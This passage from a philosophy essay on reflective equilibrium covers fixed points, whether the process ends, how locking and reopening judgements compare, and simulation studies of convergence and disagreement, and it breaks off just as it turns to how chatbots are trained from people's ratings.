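Rawls too kept some judgments in place during the process, but only provisionally. He wrote that "even the judgments we take provisionally as fixed points are liable to revision", in a passage that Millgram (2014) quotes in full in *Some Uses of Reflective Equilibrium*. Most attention has gone to "provisionally", but "fixed" also matters.

Suppose a philosopher is considering the principle that a society should arrange its economy to produce the greatest total income. She notices that it would allow shops to refuse to hire members of a racial minority if enough customers would pay more to be served by other people. Her conviction that racial discrimination is unjust is a provisional fixed point, so she rejects the principle or amends it. She can do this before she has worked out the rest of her moral views, and she can test the next principle against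 the same conviction.

Provisional fixed points therefore give her something to work with before the end. But they differ from phases an inspector has signed off, because a conviction becomes a fixed point when people hold it very firmly, whether or not they have tested it. A slaveholder in 1850 might have been just as firm about his right to own people. So fixed points are a good reply to the complaint that nothing stays in place, but they do less to answer the complaint that nobody has checked anything.

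Fixed points do get some testing during the process. If a principle that a person finds plausible for other reasons also implies one of her fixed points, she has more reason to keep that fixed point. If she has to reject one attractive principle after another to protect it, she has reason to reconsider it. The slaveholder would have found that hardly any general principle about persons allowed him to own people unless he added an exception to permit it.

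A person who gives up a fixed point may also have to reconsider several principles she rejected because they conflicted with it. This step is easy to miss, and it will be hard unless she has kept a list of what she rejected and why.

### If the end never comes

Rawls had good reason to doubt that anyone can finish. As Knight explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an argument against a principle often suggests an amended version, which attracts new arguments that suggest further versions. Someone who has to consider them all will always have more to do.

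She may also be unable to tell whether she has finished. *What Is Reflective Equilibrium?* discusses whether a conflict between a person's beliefs counts against equilibrium if she hasn't noticed it. If it didn't, people could reach equilibrium by being lazy or bad at logic. So unnoticed conflicts must count, and no one can be sure she has none.

Beisbart and Brun suggest that people have reached equilibrium in a few areas, such as elementary logic and arithmetic. For harder subjects like ethics, they treat it as an ideal that people can approach without reaching. Principles can fit judgements more or less well, and theories can be more or less simple, so one position can be closer to the ideal than another. They add that a theory can provide some understanding even if a better one exists. Newton's theory of gravity, for example, still explains the tides.

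This is a reasonable answer, as long as "closer to the ideal" doesn't mean closer to the view the person would finally hold. She can't tell how close she is to a view she has never seen. In the formal model, the man with a single opinion about promises had a theory that fitted his commitments perfectly, and he was still missing a much richer position. But she can compare her present view with her earlier one and with the rival views she knows. If it does better than all of them, she has a reason to hold it, even if she would have given it up after another ten years of reflection.

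Schmidt's definition makes the end easier to reach, since it asks people to consider what is relevant only as far as time and effort allow. Someone with only one afternoon can meet that condition, but her conclusion will be the most plausible view she could find that day, and another afternoon might change it.

In the Encyclopedia, Knight replies to Copp's complaint about drift that moral facts could stay the same while a person's equilibrium changes, and that the person's beliefs could become better justified in the meantime. Elsewhere, he answers critics who say the method doesn't determine which principles to choose. He thinks they assume there is a way to decide that doesn't depend on anyone's judgements, and he denies that there is one.

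Both points are fair, but neither helps with the woman who changed her mind about assisted dying between May and November. She can see that something may be wrong without a standard outside her own judgement, by remembering what she thought in May and asking what has changed since. Her view has developed if she has met a dying patient or read a new argument, but has merely drifted if nothing has changed. Schmidt's condition that she consider everything relevant presumably covers her own earlier reasons, but she can't consider reasons she has forgotten.

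Millgram doubts that reaching the end would validate much in any case. He thinks equilibrium can validate a set of views only where the results have to suit the people who use them. Grammar is the clearest example, because a language is a tool for communication and its rules can't be very different from what most of its speakers judge to be correct. Rawls's political theory is another, because institutions that seem unreasonable to citizens are likely to collapse. But the physicists who worked out quantum electrodynamics would have wasted their time trying to make it agree with anyone's intuitions.

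Millgram thinks that in most other areas a perfect fit should make people suspicious, because a person who insists that everything fits together is often a crank. He imagines an inventor with a team of robot scientists, each of which starts an investigation whenever it finds a contradiction among its beliefs. When a robot has no contradictions left, it stops discovering anything, so the inventor copies in some beliefs from a robot with slightly different views. Millgram suggests that people who reach equilibrium might similarly take on some of a trusted critic's opinions tentatively.

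If he is right, the argument against reflective equilibrium is mistaken about where validation comes from. A moral view would gain support by surviving objections, and someone who finished the process without meeting any serious ones would have little reason for confidence. This seems more sensible than holding that everything becomes justified at once, at the end. It also makes the third premise less troubling, since a person can meet objections at any point in the process.

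### The charge of emptiness

In many exchanges about reflective equilibrium, a critic points out a fault, such as the influence of evolution on people's judgements, and a defender replies that anyone using the wide method can take this into account. After a few such replies, the critic begins to wonder what the defender's position is.

Raz concluded that the wide method leads back to the usual arguments about the merits of different theories, and is therefore "not a method in moral philosophy at all". Singer called it "close to vacuous". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, McPherson objected that it incorporates disputes about method without settling them. If every carefully argued moral view could pass through reflective equilibrium, passing would not be a reason to prefer one of them to another.

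Scanlon accepted most of the charge. He called the method "a level playing field of intuitive justification", meaning that nobody may declare a class of considered judgements justified in advance, or exclude a class.

Scanlon's first condition forbids stage-wise validation in ethics, in which someone first establishes certain claims by a separate test and then builds on them. R. M. Hare and Brandt both proposed methods of this kind. Hare wanted to start from the logic of moral words. Brandt wanted people to find out which desires would survive what he called cognitive psychotherapy, in which a person repeatedly and vividly confronts her desires with the relevant facts. Knight cites both as evidence that reflective equilibrium has content, since neither man could have accepted it without giving up his own method. He suggests that reflective equilibrium looks empty only because so many moral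 philosophers already agree with its assumptions.

Beisbart and Brun also compare reflective equilibrium with reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Reliabilists don't have to list the reliable processes, because they can leave it to others to find out whether memory or eyesight is reliable. Beisbart and Brun think that a general theory of reflective equilibrium similarly doesn't have to determine which moral intuitions deserve trust.

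These replies show that the method isn't vacuous, but McPherson's complaint was at least partly that it gives people little guidance, and the replies don't show otherwise. Scanlon's two conditions stop a person from deciding in advance which view is best, but they don't help her recognise which one is best at the end. She needs additional standards for that, such as Daniels's requirement that background theories have independent support, or Rechnitzer's requirement that each change be backed by a plausible argument. A philosopher who says only that she used reflective equilibrium therefore tells her readers very little about what she checked.

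### Judgements that logicians don't revise

Goodman introduced the method for logic, but Martin thinks logicians use a different one. According to his account, logical predictivism, they choose between rival theories by comparing how much each explains and how accurate its predictions are. To make a prediction, a logician works out which inferences would be valid if her theory were correct. She then checks the prediction against people's judgements about particular inferences, such as the steps that mathematicians accept in their proofs.

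Brun and colleagues report that Martin sees three conflicts with reflective equilibrium. He thinks some judgements about the steps in mathematical proofs are not open to revision. He also thinks logicians want their theories to explain why inferences are valid, not merely to cohere with judgements about them. Finally, he holds that it can be rational to keep a theory that is inconsistent with some of those judgements, without changing either.

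The history of logic offers some support for this. From the sixteenth century, logicians knew that Aristotle's theory of the syllogism could not account for some proofs in Euclid's *Elements*. Nobody took this as a reason to reject Euclid's proofs, but logicians didn't immediately give up Aristotle's theory either, because they had nothing better to replace it with.

Martin's account is only partly an example of stage-wise validation. The judgements about proofs are settled, but the theories built on them remain open, and a theory can survive failing some of its tests. A theory can therefore have good support while conflicting with something its supporters accept, which counts against the argument for settling everything first.

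It is harder to see how to exempt judgements from revision in ethics. Mathematicians largely agree about which steps in a proof are acceptable. Nearly everyone also agrees that it is wrong to torture a child for fun, but hardly any serious moral theory conflicts with this judgement, so it won't help anyone choose between theories. People disagree about the judgements that would help, such as those about the footbridge and the switch. If a philosopher declared one of these exempt, her opponents would dispute the exemption.

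A judgement can also be open to revision even though nobody has had a good reason to revise it. A defender of reflective equilibrium could say that mathematicians' judgements about simple proofs are so firm, and support so much else, that no theory has come close to outweighing them. This would explain logicians' treatment of these judgements without exempting them from revision. Brun and colleagues leave it open whether defenders should answer Martin in this way or deny that logic has the features he describes.

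*What Is Reflective Equilibrium?* raises a puzzle about a person who becomes convinced by Martin's arguments while using reflective equilibrium. If she gives up the judgement that no judgement is immune to revision, it seems that another judgement could have been immune all along, as long as she revised this one first. One solution is to treat the ban on exemptions as a policy. She can be willing to hear arguments against any of her judgements without believing that each of them could turn out to be false.

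### A judgement locked at 0.9

Suppose the trustees of two charities both judge that giving homeless people cash would be wrong, because they expect it to do more harm than good. Both boards give this judgement a probability of 0.9. The first board works in stages. Once a judgement has a probability of at least 0.85, the board locks it and plans its other work around it. The second board keeps all its judgements open to revision.

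A year later, a careful trial finds that people who received cash mostly spent it on rent and food. Suppose that this result is 20 times as likely if the judgement is false as it is if the judgement is true. Before the trial, the odds were 9 to 1 in favour of the judgement. The new evidence changes them to 9 to 20, so the probability should now be

9/(9 + 20) = 9/29, or about 0.31.

The first board keeps the judgement because it passed the test a year ago. The second drops it and starts to give out cash.

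The first board's mistake was refusing to consider later evidence, not relying on a judgement with a probability of 0.9. By refusing, it treated the judgement as if its probability were 1, the only level of confidence that contrary evidence can't reduce. If the boards had started at 0.999, the same trial would have lowered their confidence to 999/1,019, or about 0.98. They would have been right to keep the judgement, though it would have been just as open to revision.

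Locking also becomes riskier as the stages add up. Suppose the first board locks ten independent judgements, each with a 0.9 probability of being true. The probability that all ten are true is 0.9^10, or about 0.35. So although each judgement passed, the plans built on them probably rest on at least one false judgement. This is less of a problem in mathematics, because a carefully checked proof leaves very little doubt about each lemma.

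The example is unfair to the first board because it assumes that both boards judge the new evidence correctly. Suppose a donor has offered the charities a large sum on condition that they hand it out as cash. The trial was small and badly run, and its result is only twice as likely if the judgement is false as if it is true, so the judgement's probability should fall to 9/11, or about 0.82. But the second board wants the money, persuades itself that the evidence is 20 to 1 against the judgement, and drops it. The lock protects the first board from this rationalisation. Which procedure works better depends partly on whether people judge more honestly before they know what they stand to gain.

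Validating each stage also makes planning easier. The staff of the first charity can plan a year's work without wondering whether the trustees will change their minds partway through. Mistakes are easier to find, too. If cracks appear in a wall built on properly inspected foundations, the builders can start by checking the wall. But someone who has spent years adjusting her moral views to each other, and then finds that they imply something monstrous, may have no idea which adjustment caused the problem.

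However, locking a judgement also preserves any error it contained when it passed. If the people in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiment had locked their first answers about the switch, their settled judgements would have reflected the order in which they saw the cases.

None of the advantages requires judgements to be locked permanently. An inspector can order builders to open up a wall, and a court of appeal can overturn a verdict. But the first board would need to decide how much evidence is enough to reopen a judgement. If it reopened one whenever the probability fell below 0.85, evidence of about 1.6 to 1 against it would be enough, and the trustees would be arguing about cash at every meeting. If it reopened one only when it was more likely to be false than true, the board would need evidence stronger than 9 to 1. The good trial would still be strong enough to overturn the judgement,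 but weak evidence would not.

### Acting before the end

Someone who has to make an irreversible decision can't wait for equilibrium. The doctor treating the boy who needs a blood transfusion may have an hour. If she gives him the blood against his parents' wishes, she can't undo it, and if she doesn't, he will die. Doing nothing while she reflects would amount to withholding the blood, so her unfinished reflection is no reason to do nothing.

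She needs a judgement that is better supported than the alternative when she has to act. This fits the legal philosopher Wibren van der Burg's pragmatist version of reflective equilibrium. According to Brun and colleagues, its aims include right action, moral understanding and self-improvement. Van der Burg isn't troubled that the method can't guarantee truth or certainty, because he expects people's views to contain mistakes whatever they do.

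Irreversibility still makes a difference. The charity that gives out cash can stop if things go badly, so it can learn from the results. If the doctor lets the boy die and changes her mind next week, she can apologise to his family and treat the next patient differently, but she can't bring him back.

She should therefore use the hour to check whatever could change her decision, such as whether another treatment would work. She can leave other questions until later, such as whether a fifteen-year-old may refuse blood, although she would have to settle that before she reached equilibrium.

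She can also ask whether the positions she takes seriously agree about this case. Perhaps she can't decide whether parents have authority because they usually know what is good for their child, or because families need some freedom from interference. If she thinks that neither reason gives parents the authority to let a child die, she can give the blood without choosing between them.

If the positions disagree, she has to consider how bad each mistake would be. Let *p* be the probability that she ought to give the blood, and suppose that wrongly letting the boy die would be *L* times as bad as wrongly overruling his parents. Giving the blood has the lower expected cost if 1 − *p* is less than *pL*, which is the case when

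*p* > 1/(1 + *L*).

If *L* is 9, the doctor should give the blood as long as *p* is above 0.1. But the value of *L* is itself a moral judgement that comes from the same unfinished process. Parents who believe that a transfusion would deprive their son of eternal life would put *L* far below 1. The doctor can use the formula to see what the disagreement is about, but she still has to take a side.

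Sometimes one option allows the decision to be changed later. A government that is unsure whether capital punishment is ever right can keep a prisoner in jail while it continues to think, but it can't reverse an execution. Incomplete reflection is then a good reason to wait. It is a weaker reason when the delay would harm someone else, as it would harm the boy.

### Checkpoints that can be reopened

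These cases suggest a mixed procedure. When a judgement has survived serious testing, the person writes it down, along with her reasons and a note of what she has built on it. She then relies on it unless she can state a reason to reopen it, such as a new fact, an argument she hadn't considered or a mistake in her original reasoning. If she changes it, she reviews whatever depended on it.

The British reform of the double jeopardy rule turned some acquittals from locked stages into checkpoints of roughly this kind. Prosecutors need strong new evidence to reopen one. One reason to keep the lock, as the German court did, is that acquitted people need to be able to get on with their lives. Usually no one depends that much on a person's private moral judgements, so she has less reason to make them hard to reopen.

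Checkpoints would help with drift. The woman who changed her mind about assisted dying could look up what she wrote in May. If she had no new reasons to add, she could keep her earlier view or at least admit that she was now weighing the same reasons differently. Millgram notes that couples often come to share opinions that disappear after they separate. He takes this as a sign that the partners had accommodated each other without a legitimate reason to change their views. If they had written down their reasons, they would have noticed this earlier.

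The procedure also fits within reflective equilibrium. It doesn't exempt any class of judgements in advance, so it satisfies Scanlon's conditions. A person may still reconsider any judgement, and the procedure affects only when she does so.

It can fail in several ways, though. Most obviously, many small reasons may together be enough to reopen a judgement when none is enough alone. Suppose the first charity reopens a judgement only for evidence stronger than 9 to 1, and it receives five independent reports, each twice as likely if the judgement is false as if it is true. Together they amount to 32 to 1 against the judgement, which lowers its probability from 0.9 to 9/41, or about 0.22. The trustees need to keep a running total of the evidence, because no single report would lead them to reopen the judgement.

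Two judgements may also need to change together. If each seems to confirm the other, the person will not see the problem by reviewing them one at a time. She should therefore occasionally review several checkpoints together, even if nothing in particular has gone wrong.

She also has to decide whether a conflict with an attractive principle is enough reason to reopen a judgement. If it never is, principles can no longer correct judgements, and she has given up half of the method. But if it always is, the checkpoint won't stop her from explaining away judgements she finds inconvenient. A reasonable compromise is to count the conflict only if the principle has independent support. She should make an exception for what Rawls called Socratic discoveries, because someone who sees that his views all favour people like himself has good reason to reopen them, even without new evidence or a rival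 principle.

Finally, the list of acceptable reasons comes from her own judgement, and she may have to revise it too. If she can revise it whenever she likes, she can add a new reason just when she wants to escape an old judgement. One precaution is to apply a new reason only to cases that come after the one that prompted it. The double jeopardy reform illustrates the drawback of this precaution. Parliament applied the new rule to earlier acquittals as well; otherwise, William Dunlop could not have been tried again for killing Julie Hogg.

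## Whether the process leads to one answer

One objection to reflective equilibrium is that two people could both follow the method carefully and still reach opposite conclusions, for example about assisted dying. In *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, Freivogel (2023) traces this objection to the early replies to Rawls. He reports that Folke Tersman, who defends the method, finds it the most troubling objection.

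Kelly and McGrath distinguish two questions. The first is whether one person could reach different equilibria from the same starting point. The second is whether people with different starting points would reach the same equilibrium. If one person's judgements allow several equilibria, people with different judgements have little reason to expect to agree. But even if each person could reach only one equilibrium, it might not be the same one for everybody.

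### Why several answers would be a problem

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin pointed out in the 1970s that the results of Rawls's method depend on which theories people compare, since nobody can compare more than a few, and on which convictions those people share at the outset. Another group, or the same group fifty years later, might get a different result. Dworkin thought this would badly damage the method if moral convictions were like observations of an independent moral reality. He preferred to treat convictions as material for building a consistent set of principles that officials can act on. A community can do that without claiming that every other community must build the same set.

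According to Freivogel, D. W. Haslett and Sem de Maagt both suspected that the method borders on a relativism in which anything goes. De Maagt argued that the method can't support the objectivity of morality if there may be as many equilibria as starting points, and that it gives people who disagree no way to resolve their disagreement.

It matters whether the different answers come from one starting point or from several. Suppose two detectives have different evidence, which gives one good reason to suspect the butler and the other good reason to suspect the gardener. Both can be justified, although at most one is right. People who reach different moral views from different convictions may be in a similar position. The comparison makes their position look a little better than it is, because detectives can pool their evidence, whereas two people who find each other's basic convictions incredible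 may have little to pool.

A detective who realises she would have named either of two suspects, depending on which file she opened first, shouldn't be confident in her answer. Someone who could have reached either of two opposing moral views from the same initial judgements, by equally good steps, has the same reason for doubt.

Rawls asked in *A Theory of Justice* whether reflective equilibrium is unique, but declined to speculate. In 1974 he added that people might hold many contrary moral conceptions even if everyone reached a wide equilibrium. This didn't trouble him, because he had set aside the question of moral truth. Knight, by contrast, wants the method to justify beliefs. He replies that every way of choosing principles relies on someone's judgements. That may be correct, but it gives a person no more reason to trust the view she happened to reach.

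Scanlon replies, more usefully, that someone who learns that other people have reached a different equilibrium has to take this into account, which may upset her own equilibrium. So two people who discover that they disagree haven't finished the process, and they may never finish it if each concludes that the other has made a mistake.

### One person, one starting point

Daniel Bonevac and Tristram McPherson argue that a person's result can depend on the path she takes, because the method doesn't specify the order of her revisions or always determine which revision to make. The formal model's worked example is one such case. Two theories tied, so the woman could end up with either of two opposite moralities.

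Freivogel used the same model, which Beisbart, Betz and Brun published in 2021, to find out how common such cases are. He generated 13,000 random sets of inferential relations, each with seven sentences, and ran the model from two random sets of initial commitments on each, for a total of 26,000 set-ups. He gave account a weight of 0.55, systematicity 0.35 and faithfulness 0.10. Whenever several options tied, the program followed all of them.

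He counted only full equilibria, the resting states with the best possible score and a perfect fit, because he argued that the method's critics need to show that its best results diverge. Its defenders could blame any other divergence on an incomplete process. Of the 26,000 set-ups, 13,621 led to at least one full equilibrium, and 10,440 of those (77 per cent) led to exactly one. The remaining set-ups, nearly half of the total, led to none.

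Freivogel expects real people to have more possible results than these agents. Tanja Rechnitzer's application of the method to the precautionary principle involves well over a hundred elements, and a pool of a hundred sentences would allow 3^100 sets of commitments, a number with 48 digits. He thinks this leaves far more room for ties. But many ties in the model arise because it counts every commitment equally. If it took into account how firmly a person holds each one, two theories would seldom get the same score. Real people can't calculate scores to three decimal places, though, so they may still be free to choose either of two theories that are nearly equally good.

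A comment in a 2013 online discussion, *A couple of quick points about "reflective equilibrium"*, mentions the further possibility that a person might keep changing her mind as she reconsiders arguments, and never settle. The model excludes this only because it holds fixed several things that people often change when they reflect.

### Two people, two starting points

Freivogel also used the 13,000 pairs of starting points to compare two agents who reason about the same sentences but begin with different views. In 2,444 pairs, each agent could reach exactly one full equilibrium. Both reached the same one in 648 of these pairs, or 27 per cent.

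This is more agreement than chance alone would produce. In a separate set of simulations, agents reasoning about the same seven sentences typically had about 22 full equilibria between them. If all 22 were equally easy to reach, two agents would reach the same one by chance less than 5 per cent of the time. But many more starting points lead to some equilibria than to others, so chance probably explains more agreement than that.

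Two people can also agree in part. Freivogel borrows a distinction from Tersman, who calls two systems of belief incompatible if one contains a belief that the other implies is false. Compatible systems may still differ, because one person may have views on matters where the other has none. Among pairs in which both agents could reach a full equilibrium, 7 per cent had compatible views at the start and 31 per cent did at the end.

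Part of this fall probably occurred because agents resolved their own contradictions, rather than because they moved closer to each other. Freivogel counts two positions as incompatible whenever either contradicts itself. An agent may start with inconsistent commitments, but her commitments in a full equilibrium are always consistent.

He also measured how similar the agents' views were, sentence by sentence, on a scale from 0 to 1. A contradiction lowered the score twice as much as a sentence on which only one agent had a view. The average rose modestly, from 0.46 to 0.57.

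He repeated the simulations with four other combinations of weights:

| Weights for account, systematicity and faithfulness | One agent's result was unique | Two agents reached the same result | Compatible at the start | Compatible at the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.35, 0.55, 0.10 | 83% | 34% | 18% | 57% |
| 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 78% | 31% | 5% | 31% |
| 0.55, 0.35, 0.10 | 77% | 27% | 7% | 31% |
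| 0.55, 0.20, 0.25 | 79% | 24% | 13% | 30% |
| 0.46, 0.10, 0.44 | 78% | 15% | 13% | 23% |

Freivogel suggests that systematicity explains the gain in agreement, because few theories are both simple and broad, so agents who want such theories have fewer to choose from. The top row supports this explanation, but the row with the least weight on systematicity also has the most weight on faithfulness, so these runs can't separate the two effects. Agents reached the same result more often when faithfulness had less weight, as one would expect if people disagree partly because they hold on to their starting views.

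A preference for simple theories can also lead people to incompatible views. Of the pairs of agents whose views were compatible at the start, 17 per cent ended up with incompatible ones. In these cases, only complicated theories could account for both agents' commitments. Each agent chose a simpler theory that suited her own commitments, and the two simpler theories contradicted each other.

### Whether anything goes

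To test the charge that anything goes, Freivogel took 30 sets of inferential relations and ran the model from every possible starting point, 2,186 for each set. A median of 870 starting points led to a full equilibrium, but to only 22 different ones. De Maagt suspected that there might be as many equilibria as starting points, which is false of this model. The result is closer to what Michael DePaul expected, that wide reflective equilibrium would lead people to converge on a small number of significantly different moral views.

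The charge could also be that every claim appears in somebody's equilibrium and its negation in somebody else's. Freivogel found that this was true of every sentence in all 30 sets.

The model could hardly have produced a different result. An agent whose initial commitments exactly match a theory with one principle gets a perfect score, as the random killer might, and has no reason to change anything. Freivogel tried every starting point, so he was bound to include such an agent for every sentence that doesn't contradict itself.

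Freivogel doesn't think this counts against the method, because agents with such different equilibria also had different starting points. From a single starting point, an agent's possible results included every sentence and its negation in only 8 of 30,879 simulations. Following Scanlon and Tersman, he also argues that people who find they have reached drastically different views should suspect that they are not all in equilibrium. The agents in his simulations never discover such differences, because they have no contact with each other.

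### Agents who learn one case at a time

Agents in the 2021 model consider every sentence at once. In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (2023), Baumgaertner and Lassiter wanted to represent people who encounter cases one at a time, as philosophers do when someone publishes a new thought experiment.

Each agent in their model has to learn a rule for sorting cases. A case consists of answers to five yes-or-no questions, so there are 32 possible cases. If the topic were theft, for example, the questions might include whether the owner objected and whether the taker meant to keep the thing. A rule consists of a central case and a tolerance, which is the number of answers on which another case may differ from the central one and still fall under the rule. If the central case is "yes" to all five questions and the tolerance is one, the rule covers that case and the five cases with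 a single "no". Leaving out rules that cover everything or nothing, there are 32 × 4 = 128 rules, so two agents who chose at random would agree less than 1 per cent of the time.

Some cases come with an intuition that the agent should accept or reject them. If an intuition conflicts with her rule, she can move the central case, change the tolerance, suppress the intuition or postpone the case. Most agents use a favourite strategy at least 90 per cent of the time. Once an agent has classified a case, she never reconsiders it, and any later change to her rule has to respect that classification. Every agent is therefore certain to reach her own equilibrium.

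Baumgaertner and Lassiter ran the model with groups of ten agents who didn't communicate. When the agents started with different rules, they reached close to ten different equilibria on average. Starting with the same rule helped, but agents still reached different equilibria. The number fell reliably only when the agents also shared their deliberative habits, their ranking of the features, the proportion of cases they had intuitions about and the order in which they considered the cases, and even then some groups failed to agree.

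In Baumgaertner and Lassiter's model, more intuitions made agreement less likely. Each additional intuition can conflict with an agent's rule, and another agent may resolve that conflict differently. The result is surprising if intuitions are treated as evidence, since more evidence usually brings people together. Baumgaertner and Lassiter also tried tying the intuitions to a single feature that a case needed in order to seem acceptable, but this helped only when no more than about a tenth of the cases had intuitions.

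Agents who preferred to change their tolerance agreed more often than agents who preferred to move the central case. But they had fewer positions to choose from, and some became so strict that they accepted no cases, not even the central one.

These results seem much worse for the method than Freivogel's, but Baumgaertner and Lassiter's agents never reopen a case. Each early classification restricts all later ones, so two agents who meet the same cases in a different order can end up far apart. Baumgaertner and Lassiter chose this simplification because it guarantees that each agent reaches an equilibrium, and they expect that more realistic agents would find it harder to reach one. That is plausible for a single agent, but agents who could undo an early choice might well agree more often. Their result is therefore at least as much a reason to avoid locking judgements as to avoid leaving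 them open.

### When the agents can talk

In a second study, which Brun and colleagues summarise, Baumgaertner and Lassiter let agents announce each classification to their neighbours. An announcement works like a weak legal precedent, since a neighbour doesn't have to copy it and mainly uses it to break ties. If her intuition about a case conflicts with her rule, she considers changing whichever of the two also conflicts with the announcement.

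The more connections there were between the agents, the more likely they were to settle on the same rule. This doesn't contradict the first study, in which nobody communicated. These agents rarely agreed when they reflected independently, but a small amount of influence made agreement considerably more likely.

The second study also gave the agents an easier task. In the first, intuitions were usually scattered over the cases at random, so there might be no rule that fitted them all. In the second, the intuitions always pointed to one correct rule. Even so, groups of seven in which everyone heard everyone else didn't always find it. When only three cases had intuitions, the largest group of agents to find the correct rule had fewer than two members on average.

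The rule a group agrees on in this way may also depend on who spoke first and which cases its members happened to consider. People who agree because they have heard each other's verdicts provide less support for their view than people who reached it separately. If a philosophy teacher tells students what most philosophers think about the footbridge case before asking for their own judgements, more of them will agree, but their agreement will be weak evidence about what is right in that case.

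### What such small models can show

These models have no moral content. Freivogel's sentences are letters with random relations between them, and Baumgaertner and Lassiter's cases are strings of yes and no. The 27 per cent figure is therefore not an estimate of how often two people would agree about abortion or taxation. Real people's starting convictions aren't random, because they grow up among other people, and they usually share far more than two randomly generated agents do. But they also disagree about which arguments are valid and how much simplicity matters, which Freivogel's paired agents never do.

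The models are better at testing general claims. A single model in which an initial difference disappears is enough to refute the claim that the method must preserve every such difference. Both models also refute the claim that people who share a starting point and follow the method perfectly must agree. The models can also suggest causes to look for in actual disputes. When two philosophers disagree, it is worth asking whether one of them cares more about simplicity, or whether they considered the cases in a different order, before concluding that they have different values.

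Freivogel's model can't show whether agreement would be a good sign. Its agents come closer together largely because they prefer simple theories or give up their initial commitments. Neither tendency brings them closer to the moral truth unless the truth is simple or their initial commitments were wrong.

### Disagreement among peers

Tersman tries to prevent disagreement by restricting which judgements enter the process. Brun and colleagues explain that he draws on a debate about how to respond when a peer, someone about as well informed and as good at judging the matter as oneself, disagrees. Conciliationists hold that a person who discovers such a disagreement should take it seriously, for instance by giving both views equal weight. Tersman concludes that if a peer rejects one of a person's judgements, that person can't treat it as a considered judgement and shouldn't use it as an input.

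If everyone did this, people would start with more similar judgements and would be less likely to reach radically different equilibria. But they would start with fewer judgements, so several theories might fit those judgements equally well. Tersman acknowledges this drawback.

In the 2021 model, two people who agree on three of five judgements can end up with different principles. Suppose Anna and Ben both think that people must keep a promise when breaking it would do just as much good, that they must keep one when keeping it would do more good, and that they must help a lost child. Anna also thinks that people must keep a promise when breaking it would do slightly more good, and that they don't have to break one to save a stranger's life. Ben disagrees with her about both. With the weights from the original worked example, Anna can only reach the principle that people must always keep their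 promises, and Ben can only reach the principle that they must always do the most good.

Now suppose they regard each other as peers and set aside the two disputed judgements. They then start with identical commitments, but the two theories are tied, so either person could end up with either principle. If they break the tie at random, they will still disagree half the time, and neither will have any reason to prefer their own conclusion. Tersman's proposal removes the disagreement between their starting points, but it makes each person's result arbitrary.

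The example is extreme, since most people share far more than these three judgements. But the problem is likely to be common, because the judgements that would help someone choose between moral theories are mostly the ones people dispute.

Critics have also asked how a person could know that someone who disagrees with her about a great deal is her moral peer. Tersman replies that people agree on some moral principles, and that a person can check whether someone is her peer even when the two disagree. Others reject conciliationism and think a person may sometimes stand by her judgement. Tersman thinks this is plausible only in cases unlike that of someone trying to justify her moral views.

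An early opponent of slavery is a harder case for Tersman. She could disqualify the slaveholders because they stood to gain, but she would also have met thoughtful people with no money in the trade who thought slavery acceptable. If she had counted them as peers, she would have had to exclude from the process her conviction that slavery was wrong. She could still have opposed slavery if her other judgements led her to, but she would have lost the judgement that mattered most. It seems better for her to keep the conviction and treat the disagreement as a reason to re-examine it, which is closer to Scanlon's advice than to Tersman's.

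### Equilibrium in public

Laws apply to everyone, including people who disagree with them, so political philosophers have a special reason to want an equilibrium that many people share. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls no longer expected citizens of a free society to agree on a complete moral or religious outlook. He hoped for an overlapping consensus, in which people with different outlooks accept the same conception of justice for their own reasons. A Catholic might support religious freedom because she thinks faith has to be voluntary, and a utilitarian might support it because he thinks persecution causes misery.

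Rawls later described full reflective equilibrium, in which every citizen is in wide equilibrium, has considered the arguments of the others, and accepts the same public conception of justice. This is unrelated to the full equilibria of the formal model. Each citizen revises her own views, without a philosopher or official doing it for her. That is attractive, but it also means that no single person can bring the state about.

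Richard Lohse used simulations to study when an overlapping consensus is likely. In his version of the 2021 model, as Brun and colleagues describe it, citizens revise their views piecemeal and can't survey all possible theories. They share a set of arguments that connect several ethical doctrines, a political conception of justice and various other claims. The citizens start with different commitments, and each one reasons alone. Lohse found that consensus on the political conception became more likely when more of the doctrines implied it.

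This supports Rawls's view that most of the doctrines would have to imply the conception. It isn't very surprising, since a citizen who accepts a doctrine has a reason to accept what follows from it. Rawls's hope would be easier to fulfil if people could also agree when their doctrines contain nothing about justice. Lohse found indications that a different arrangement favours consensus too, and he explored the subject further in an extensive simulation study for his dissertation, *Pluralism, Consensus, and Justification*.

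For their book *Disadvantage* (2007), Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit interviewed disadvantaged people, and people who provide services to them, in Britain and Israel. They began with a list, based on Martha Nussbaum's work, of what a person needs to be able to do or be to live well, and asked the interviewees what was missing and what mattered most. The interviews led them to add several items, including being able to do good to others. The interviewees could reconsider their answers during the conversation, but Wolff and de-Shalit decided how to change the theory.

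The public has a smaller part in Alice Baderin's proposal, since people only supply judgements about cases and the philosopher does all the revising.

Julian Savulescu, Christopher Gyngell and Guy Kahane propose a method called collective reflective equilibrium in practice, which starts from surveys of public attitudes. They illustrate it with the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which millions of people chose whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. They want policymakers and their advisers to look for a position that brings public attitudes and competing ethical principles into agreement, rather than simply adopt the most popular answers. Policymakers and advisers may disregard attitudes they can't defend, such as a preference for sparing people of higher social status, which conflicts with widely accepted principles against discrimination.

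Here too, the public supplies judgements and a small group revises them. The judgements are less considered than Rawls wanted, since people answered quickly and may have been influenced by the order of the cases. Participants might have changed their answers after seeing the principles and the other side's arguments, but a survey doesn't include that step.

Pooling people's answers can also produce a contradiction even when each person is consistent, a problem that Christian List and Philip Pettit have studied in general form. Suppose three people consider whether a car must always save the greater number, whether swerving would save the greater number, and whether the car must swerve. The first says yes to all three. The second accepts the principle but thinks swerving would not save more people, and the third thinks swerving would save more people but rejects the principle, so both say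 the car need not swerve. A majority then accepts the principle, a majority thinks swerving would save more people, and a majority denies that the car must swerve. Whoever turns these answers into a policy must overrule the majority on one of the three questions.

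## How a machine could learn values by mutual revision

Companies that train chatbots also have to turn many people's judgements into one policy. A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that has learned how to continue a piece of text by training on an enormous collection of human writing. After this training alone, it may continue a racist joke as readily as a recipe, so developers train it further to give answers that people approve of.

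### Ratings first

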